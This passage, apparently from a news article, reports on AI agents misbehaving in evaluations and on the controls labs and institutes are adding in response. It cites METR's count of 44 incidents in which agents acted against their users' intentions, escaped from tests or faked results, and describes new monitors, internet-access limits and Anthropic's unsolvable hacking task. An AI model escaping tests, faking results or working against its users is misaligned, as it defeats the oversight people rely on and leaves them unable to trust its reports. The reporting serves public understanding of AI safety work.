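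Three organisations reported versions of this behaviour within two weeks, which also makes it hard to call the attack an outlier. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. The incidents vary widely in seriousness, and nobody knows how many harmless runs to compare them with. They do show that the problem isn't limited to one company or one badly designed test.

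### Changes since the summer

OpenAI has strengthened the barriers around its research systems and is building tools that can stop a whole class of tests at once. The AI Security Institute now requires a specific reason before it connects an agent to the internet, and is introducing monitors that can block an action during a test.

These measures make it harder for agents to do damage, but companies also need to know before release whether a model is likely to attempt it. In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misconduct this severe. It has since added a hacking task that can't be solved within the rules, to test whether a model will break them. The company says the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find in advance, and that training models not to cheat gets harder as they become more capable.
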